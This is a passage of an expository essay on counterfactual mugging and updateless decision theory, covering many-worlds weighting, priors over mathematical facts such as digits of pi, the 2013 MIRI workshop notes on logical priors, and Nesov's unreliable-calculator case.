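Price does not discuss Omega, but either attitude could change an agent's answer. If losing $100 is trivial, the agent that wants a guaranteed jackpot pays even when heads has a weight of 0.001 and the weighted sum is −$89.90. If Omega instead tosses a fair quantum coin, asks for $100,000 and offers $10,000,000, the weighted sum favours paying by $4,950,000. But an agent that would be ruined by losing $100,000, and will not let any successor be ruined, refuses however large the prize is.

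Wallace answers proposals of this kind by showing which of his axioms they violate. Price replies that the axioms assume an agent values only what happens within branches, not how good and bad fortune are spread across them. He gives the analogy of a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it unjust.

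The philosopher David Papineau offers a different defence. He argues that nobody can explain why ordinary probabilities should guide choice either, so believers in many worlds may simply assume that weights should. Price answers that ordinary probabilities are meant to guide people who do not know what will exist. An agent that knows every branch will exist does not need that kind of guidance.

In a 2007 panel discussion, Greaves replied to Price that problems of fair distribution involve different people, whereas all of an agent's successors are the agent. This answer is reasonable before the toss, but after the toss, the person Omega asks for money and the person it may pay are different people by her own account. Price's objection is therefore harder to answer for the many-worlds rule than for Greaves's view.

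Price does not think it matters whether the two are the same person, since people can care about a future they will not live to see. He imagines someone planning for a group of children who then learns he will be reborn as one of them. The reborn person may still care about the whole group. If he cares only about himself, Price says, the planner has not survived in any sense that matters here. By this standard, an agent that cared about both branches before the toss and only about its own afterwards has changed its values. A selfish agent can reply that it has always cared about its own future, which now lies entirely in the tails branch.

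### Reading the prior as a measure of concern

Greaves replaces the probability of a branch with how much an agent cares about it. Dai's version of UDT already allowed the prior probabilities of possible worlds to be read the same way. On this reading, an agent that sees tails can be certain the coin landed tails and still give half its concern to the world where it landed heads, so it no longer has to act on a probability it knows is out of date.

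Ordinary learning still works on this reading, because the barometer calculation is the same whether its weights stand for belief or for concern. Updating means no longer caring about worlds that the observation rules out. A payer and a refuser can agree on every fact about the coin and disagree only about whether seeing tails should change what they care about.

If UDT's prior measures how much an agent cares about each world, it is harder to say that an agent who refuses to pay is making a mistake. With a quantum coin, the weights come from physics, though philosophers dispute whether an agent has to care in proportion to them. Nothing similar determines how much an agent should care about a world that was merely possible. An agent that gave the heads world 0.005 of its concern from the start, and the tails world the rest, would value paying at 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50.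 It would refuse, and it would be following UDT correctly. We could not infer from its choices how much it cared about the heads world, because caring little about a world has the same effect on choices as placing a low value on money there.

The object of this concern is also unclear. Price allows agents to care about anything as long as it is real. If many-worlds is true, the person in the heads branch of a fair quantum coin flip is real, but with an ordinary coin nobody is there to receive the $10,000, unless every possible world exists, as the philosopher David Lewis believed. A UDT agent that pays in the ordinary case must care about how things would have gone, and many people may find that they don't.

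The compromise suggested for the two-sided mugging, giving other branches less weight, can also be used here. Suppose an agent in the tails branch values a dollar in the heads branch at k times a dollar in its own. If w is the weight of heads (for a UDT agent, its prior probability), paying is better when k × w × $10,000 exceeds (1 − w) × $100, that is, when w exceeds 1/(100k + 1).

| Relative concern k for the heads branch | Paying is better if w is above |
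|---|---|
| 1 | 1/101, or about 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1/51, or about 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1/11, or about 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Never better |

Some people may find this closer to their actual values than either extreme. They might care about others equally in every branch, but care about their own comfort only in the branch they are in. Their k would be close to 1 if the money were going to charity in both branches, and much lower if they wanted to spend it on themselves.

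Suppose the coin is fair and the prize is only $101. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50, so a UDT agent that cares equally about both branches pays. An agent with a k of 0.9 values paying after tails at 0.5 × 0.9 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = −$4.55 and refuses. Before the toss, however, it had no branch of its own to favour, and it would have spent up to $0.50 on a contract that bound it to pay. With a fair coin and any k between 0 and 1, the agent would agree to the deal before the toss but refuse to pay after tails whenever the prize is between $100 and $100/k.

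## When the coin is a fact of mathematics

An agent that refuses to pay after tails can still agree that the coin might have landed heads. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the toss with a digit of pi, which could not have been different. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid if the digit had been even.

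An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads. But there is no possible world in which the 10,000th digit of pi is odd, just as there is none with a largest prime number, so nobody could have received the prize. Nesov was challenging the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different. In his view, what "could" happen is whatever an agent has to consider while deciding, and an agent that doesn't know the digit has to consider both even and odd.

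### A prior over mathematical facts

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks the reader for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the digit, but nobody knows what it is. Someone who had to bet on whether it is even or odd would reasonably give each a probability of 1/2. A logical prior, or prior over mathematical facts, assigns such probabilities to statements the agent has not yet proved or refuted.

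Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a prior. If a statement follows from some axioms, it is true whenever they are, so it must be at least as probable as they are. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic should then be certain of the parity of every digit of pi. A reader of Cousin_it's post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raised this difficulty. Another replied that a probability of 0.5 is consistent with what the agent has worked out so far, just as an early physicist could reasonably think Newton's laws were exactly true. This reply defends the bet but does not supply rules for the probabilities. A logical prior has to give some weight to sets of contradictory statements, as long as the contradiction is hard to find.

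With a prior of 0.5 for each parity, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with an ordinary coin. But here the agent can discover by reasoning alone that one of the two cases in that calculation is impossible.

### The argument from earlier bets

Cousin_it argues that an agent that bets on unknown digits must also pay Omega. In the example, an AI system has to write a program that will later face Omega, with the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The system cannot calculate the digit, but the program will have enough computing power to do so. Any money the program wins or loses is the system's.

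1. The system has one thing to decide, which is whether the program pays if Omega asks.
2. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
3. The system thinks both parities equally likely, so it values the bet at $4,950 and accepts.
4. It therefore writes a program that pays even while holding a proof that the digit is even.

The program could equally be the system's own later self. UDT was meant to remove the need for agents to precommit, so an agent that follows it should pay without having been programmed to, no matter how obvious the digit has become.

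Cousin_it found this startling. From the program's point of view, Omega might as well be demanding money because 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that kept its original odds on all of arithmetic would make sacrifices for worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. A reader of Nesov's post had raised the same worry by asking whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with the number 0, which is also even. Nesov answered that few of an agent's other beliefs depend on a distant digit of pi, so it is easy to imagine changing that digit and nothing else. Far more beliefs depend on elementary facts about parity, but he thought the same principle covered those facts.

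The argument from earlier bets does not by itself go that far. An agent that has always known that 0 is even never had a reason to bet on its being odd, so it has no earlier plan that requires it to pay. But agents differ in what they find obvious. A programmer may be unable to calculate something that the finished program can calculate immediately, and the program is then committed to a bet that looks absurd to it.

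Cousin_it was responding to a problem that Dai posed in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). An agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If a certain digit of pi had been different, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that whoever got control should make what the other wanted, since this raises the expected number of paperclips from 0.5 × 10¹⁰ to 0.5 × 10²⁰, and does the same for staples. The paperclip agent now knows the digit and has control, and honouring the deal means making no paperclips.

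Dai connects this with people who build an AI system together but want different things from it. They could fix the relative weights of their goals now, but those weights might look wrong once they know more mathematics. Or they could have the system work out the weights later by a formal bargaining rule. If the staple agent's reasoning is right, they might have to bargain while pretending to know less than they do.

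One reply to Cousin_it gives a principled reason to treat mathematical facts differently from coin flips. From an ordinary observation, an agent learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, and the value of its strategy for the whole collection stays the same. A mathematical discovery can change what the agent believes the collection contains, and so change the value of the whole strategy. The writer did not know how an agent should balance its earlier valuation against its later one, but thought that in this case the answer "seems to be 'don't pay up'".

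This is a better reason for refusing than the mere feeling that impossible worlds don't matter. But it doesn't answer the argument from earlier bets, because an agent that reasons this way would still, before calculating the digit, want to write a successor that reasons differently. The distinction also blurs if a safe contains the record of an ordinary coin toss and the safe's combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. The agent learns how the coin landed by solving the problem, and its ignorance of the toss feels exactly like its ignorance of the solution.

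### How each rule fares

CDT and EDT agents that learn that the digit is even refuse, as they do after an ordinary coin lands tails.

Under the many-worlds rule, an agent should pay when Omega uses a fair quantum coin but refuse when the outcome depends on a digit of pi. Pi has the same digits in every branch, so nobody receives the prize in any branch, and paying is worth −$100. *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) reaches the same result by listing the possible worlds and comparing their payoffs. It excludes worlds "where math is broken" because they do not correspond to anything an agent could observe.

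An agent's choice could still benefit real people if the universe is large enough. A reader of Cousin_it's post suggested that similar games are played elsewhere with the roles reversed, so a paperclip agent that honours Dai's bargain can expect staple agents there to do the same. In the mugging, Omega might be playing with other agents using other digits, about half of which are odd. An agent whose choice is linked to theirs could then pay for the sake of people who exist. This changes the problem, because Nesov's agent is supposed to decide about one digit in one game.

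The simulation argument needs a more thorough deception than before. If the digit is odd, Omega must run a copy of the agent and tell it that the digit is even. A copy that cannot calculate the digit may believe this, but one that can will detect the lie unless Omega also tampers with the calculation. Dai suggested that an agent whose own working gives "even" might ask whether the digit really is even or whether someone has altered its program. If it thinks these equally likely, and cares about the original's money, a causal reasoner again values paying at $4,950. But it pays only because it doubts its own arithmetic, and if the coin is a fact as simple as 2 + 2, it has to doubt nearly everything it can work out.

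UDT has two versions. In the first, Dai's original statement of the theory, the agent may know that its world is a program that calculates the digit and then either makes the request or considers the prize, but not know what that program does. The agent's mathematical intuition, which Dai left unspecified, handles this uncertainty. Omega's announcement doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because the agent doesn't update on what it hears, but the agent's own calculation does. The agent pays if, after calculating, it still gives the digit more than a 1/101 chance of being odd, the same threshold as for a biased coin. If it calculates "even" by a method it trusts to be right 99% of the time, it still pays, because 1% is slightly more than 1/101. If it trusts the method 99.9%, it refuses. The second version keeps its logical prior fixed whatever it calculates, so it always pays.

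| Rule | Omega says "even" and the agent cannot check | The agent has proved that the digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT, no copies | Refuses | Refuses |
| CDT or EDT, may be a copy that cares about the original | Pays | Pays only if Omega may have altered its arithmetic |
| Many-worlds rule | Refuses | Refuses |
| UDT that updates on its own calculations | Pays | Refuses |
| UDT with a fixed logical prior | Pays | Pays |

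### How Omega evaluates an impossible supposition

All the entries for UDT assume that Omega can work out what the agent would do if the digit were even, when in fact it is odd. A reader called jacobt objected that the case is not well defined until someone explains how Omega could do this. Suppose the agent always checks the digit before answering. If the digit is odd, any correct check would show that, so nothing determines what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. If the agent does not check, Omega can falsely tell it that the digit is even and see what it does. One could also ask what the agent would do if its check malfunctioned, but jacobt thought this turned the problem into one about doubting one's own faculties.

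Omega's method of prediction matters a great deal if the agent can calculate the digit. Suppose the agent does so after hearing the request, and pays only if the digit is odd. It never loses $100, because Omega actually collects the money only if the digit is even. If Omega predicts by letting the agent calculate the true digit, it will predict payment whenever the digit is odd and award the prize. The agent then gets the best outcome whether the digit is odd or even, and one participant in the early discussions saw no reason to do anything else.

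Nesov's reply was that Omega does not predict what the agent would do with the true digit. It goes into the agent's program, finds the step that calculates whether the digit is odd, and replaces the result with "no". It then runs the altered program. The agent that pays only if the digit is odd now refuses, and Omega withholds the prize. Averaging over the two parities with equal weight gives these values:

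| Agent's rule | Omega lets the agent find the true digit | Omega replaces the result with "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the digit is | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if its own calculation gives "odd" | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Replacing the result is easy when the agent receives it from outside, as with a coin toss, but a calculation may be spread across the agent's program in a form nobody would recognise as a question about pi. Nesov thought one could tell which part to change from the meaning of the problem, since the agent must somehow represent the digit Omega is talking about. He also offered a comparison in which the position of the digit is random. The 10,001st digit is 5, so a random choice between positions 10,000 and 10,001 works like a coin toss, and Omega can ask what the agent would do at the other position. This version is clear because both positions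 are possible, but it doesn't address what would follow if a particular digit were different.

A critic of Nesov's method concluded that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do if 1 were even. Omega's answer depends on how someone wrote Omega. An agent that knew the details, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself so that Omega reached the profitable answer, so no single decision rule would be one that every agent wanted to keep. The critic added that the difficulty disappears if Omega asks only what the agent would do on *being told* that the digit is even, because Omega can find out by running the agent on that input. Dai's program for the ordinary mugging works this way. With a digit of pi, though, an agent that can check what it is told may respond differently to a false statement than to a true one.

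### Logical priors and world programs

Some of Cousin_it's readers proposed using proof length to define what follows from the impossible supposition. If the digit is odd, the false supposition that it is even implies both that the agent pays and that it does not, but one proof may be much shorter than the other. It might take only a few lines to prove from the agent's program that it hands over money on receiving the answer "even". To prove the opposite, one might have to calculate a million digits, derive a contradiction, and deduce from it that the agent does not pay. Under this proposal, Omega should accept the conclusion with the shorter proof.

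The proposal matches the intuition that the short proof is about the agent and the long one is a trick. But it gives poor results if the digit has a very short proof, because the trick proof may then be the shorter one, and the agent would lose the prize even though its policy was not at fault. One defender replied that a mathematical coin should be harder to settle than simple statements about the agent. If the coin were as easy as whether 1 equals 1, even an agent planning ahead would already have known the result and would not have agreed to pay.

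Participants at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in September 2013 worked on a fuller definition. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) credits most of the ideas to its author and the researcher Paul Christiano. They wanted a rule under which an agent pays in the mugging but still calculates when it faces an ordinary bet. Suppose someone offers the agent $100 for naming the parity of the digit correctly and charges it $100 for a mistake. With a prior of 0.5, naming either parity has an expected value of zero. Calculating the digit first is worth $100, which an agent that ignored its own mathematics altogether would miss.

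Their first attempt built theories one axiom at a time, choosing at random between each new axiom and its negation unless the theory so far already settled which to add. To include theories with hidden contradictions, they rejected only those with a short proof of inconsistency. This process could get stuck if the theory had a short proof of inconsistency whether the next axiom or its negation was added.

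They next scored every complete theory by the probability that it would pass a randomly chosen test of consistency. Under their definition, one statement implies another if the best theory containing both scores as high as the best theory containing the first. The standard axioms of arithmetic then imply both that they are consistent and that they are inconsistent, because adding either claim produces no contradiction.

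The version that they thought succeeded uses random proofs. The agent gives weights to several theories, such as arithmetic plus the claim that the digit is even and arithmetic plus the claim that it is odd. One of these is inconsistent, but the agent does not know which. It samples proofs from them, with short proofs more likely than long ones. For each program B that it might run, the probability of receiving utility u is

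(chance of sampling a proof that running B yields u) / (chance of sampling a proof that running B yields any particular utility).

For example, if each extra step halves the chance of sampling a proof, a proof three steps shorter than its only rival has eight times the weight, and its conclusion gets a probability of 8/9. Proofs that expose a contradiction are usually long, so they get little weight.

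The agent handles both problems by choosing a program to run instead of choosing an act directly. In the ordinary bet, it chooses "calculate the digit, then name the result", which wins whether the digit is odd or even. In the mugging, "calculate, then refuse if the digit is even" gets nothing in either case, while "pay if asked" has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays when asked, even if it could calculate the digit.

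The notes claim only that this rule gives the desired answers "given a suitable prior". The rule doesn't specify what makes a prior suitable, or how much weight each theory should have. The same gap appears when one writes the mugging as two world programs. In one program the agent decides whether to pay, and in the other Omega decides whether to give a reward, depending on what the agent does in the first. The problem is easy to solve with ordinary proofs if it states that the agent cares about both programs equally, but that assumption was the point in dispute.

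It isn't always the natural assumption, either. Suppose that Omega calculates the first digit of 2^65536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, and asks for $10 if it is even. If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $9 if it would have paid. The first digit is in fact 2. With equal weights, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $10 = −$0.50. But the first digits of numbers like this tend to follow Benford's law, by which small digits are more common, and an odd first digit has a probability of 0.6089. Paying is then worth

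0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 = $1.57.

An agent that knows the digit is 2 has to work out what probability it would have given an odd digit if it had not known. It must also decide what to pretend not to know. If it pretends to be unsure whether Omega used a number like this one or a digit of pi, with a 50% chance of each, the probability of an odd digit falls to about 0.554 and paying is worth about $0.53. People already dispute which earlier standpoint should count for an ordinary coin, but they can at least appeal to the coin's physical chance.

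Besides settling the weights, the agent has to consider whether Omega would still exist and play the same game if 2^65536 began with an odd digit. It also has to consider how Omega, in that impossible situation, would suppose the digit to be even, as it really is. Supposing the digit odd, and then even within that supposition, may or may not lead back to the real world.

### The unreliable calculator

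Nesov devised another case in which the mathematical fact stays the same in every branch and only the evidence for it varies. You are taking a test, and one question is whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated for you to evaluate. You have no reason to favor either answer. You type Q into an old calculator that is right 99% of the time and whose errors are random, perhaps quantum. It displays "even", so you write "even" on the test.

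Omega then asks you to consider the counterfactual in which, on the same occasion and with the same formula, the calculator displayed "odd". Only the display and its consequences are different. In that counterfactual, Omega will write the final answer you choose on the test sheet and ignore whatever your counterpart would have written. Should you tell Omega to write "even"?

There is a simple argument that you should. You are 99% sure that Q is even. A display cannot change the parity of a number, so Q is just as likely to be even in the case where the calculator displayed "odd". The calculator probably made an error there, and you can correct it.

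A calculation from the prior recommends the opposite. Before you use the calculator, there are four possibilities:

| | Calculator displays "even" | Calculator displays "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| Q is odd | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |

Your command applies to the right-hand column, where "odd" is correct with weight 0.495 and "even" with weight 0.005. An updateless agent therefore tells Omega to write "odd", although it would write "even" on its own sheet.

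These arguments differ in two ways. The updateless sum keeps the prior on Q, and it also accounts for how common the "odd" displays are. They make up 1% of the possibilities if Q is even and 99% if Q is odd. An agent could update on Q and still count the branches this way, as the many-worlds rule requires if the calculator's errors are quantum.

| Method | Value of writing "even" | Value of writing "odd" |
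|---|---|---|
| Update on Q, treat the other branch as a single sheet | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Update on Q, count branches by weight | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| Keep the prior on Q, count branches by weight | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |

The two answers are equally good by the many-worlds rule. You are probably right about Q, in which case your command affects very few sheets, but if you are wrong, it spoils nearly all of them. One reader described the choice in these terms and preferred "odd", reasoning that it is better to risk a mistake in a small fraction of the worlds than in almost all of them.

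### Replies to the calculator case

Several readers thought that the answer depended on how Omega picks the counterfactual. Nesov specified that the counterfactual covers every possible world that fits the description, so one command fills in all the sheets beneath an "odd" display. If Omega instead gives each person who saw "even" exactly one sheet to fill in, equally important whether Q is even or odd, then 99% of those people are right about Q. Even an updateless agent then tells Omega to write "even", because the weight for "even" is 0.5 × 0.99 and the weight for "odd" is 0.5 × 0.01, so the simple argument is sound for this slightly different problem.

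Another reader asked where the counterfactual departs from reality. If Omega changes only the calculator's display, the altered display is no evidence about Q and you should say "even". If the calculator itself arrived at "odd", its display is as trustworthy as the one you saw. Nesov's wording suggests the second reading, because his calculator makes its own errors.

The case also has a symmetry that favours "odd". Suppose that you and your counterpart in the other branch dictate each other's answers. If each of you tells Omega to write what your own display shows, each sheet contradicts the display in its own branch and is right only 1% of the time. If each of you tells Omega to write what the display in the other branch shows, both sheets are right 99% of the time. An agent that expects its counterpart to reason as it does should therefore defer to the other branch's display. Nesov's case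 involves no such exchange, however, so an agent that cares only about its own sheet has no reason to prefer either answer.

Mathematics matters less here than it seems to. One reader replaced Q with a coin shaken inside a sealed box and the calculator with a scanner that is right 99% of the time, and stipulated that the coin landed the same way in both branches. The numbers are identical, because the problem requires only that the branches share a fact while each has its own evidence about it. A reader on the other side imagined that two great physicists worked out Q's parity long ago and locked the answer in a safe. That answer is the same whatever the calculator displays, which makes "even" feel compelling. But you have not read it, and you and your counterpart each have only a display to go on.

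A fact can therefore be the same in two branches without your being entitled to carry your *belief* about it from one to the other. Your reason for thinking that Q is even is an event that happened only in your branch. It is easy to see what would make the belief portable. Suppose that before touching the calculator you had worked through the formula by a method that is right 99.99% of the time, and got "even". The counterfactual differs only in the display, so your counterpart got the same result from the same work. The updateless weights are now

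0.5 × 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.0049995 for "even", and
0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.0000495 for "odd",

and "even" wins by about 101 to 1. The agent still hasn't updated its prior on Q. It can use the earlier work because that work belongs to both branches.

Another variation replaces the calculator with a perfectly reliable theorem prover, which displays "Working" until it finds an answer. You plan to wait five minutes and then guess. After four minutes, the prover displays "Proven", meaning that Q is even. Omega asks you what to write in the branch where the prover still displayed "Working" after five minutes. Suppose the prover has an 80% chance of finishing in time whether Q is even or odd. The "Working" branches then have a prior weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for each parity, so the display there is not evidence for either one.

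Most people would say "even" without hesitation, and an updateless agent can agree if Omega acts only on commands that someone actually gives. If Q were odd, a reliable prover would never display "Proven", so nobody would give the command and it could do no harm. But if Omega also considers what you *would* have commanded had the prover displayed "Proven" for an odd Q, and writes that down, the weights are equal and the proof gives the updateless agent no reason to prefer "even". Its answer depends on how Omega treats something that cannot happen, as it did with the digit of pi. In the pi case, the digit itself distinguishes the two branches, so no calculation of it can belong to both.
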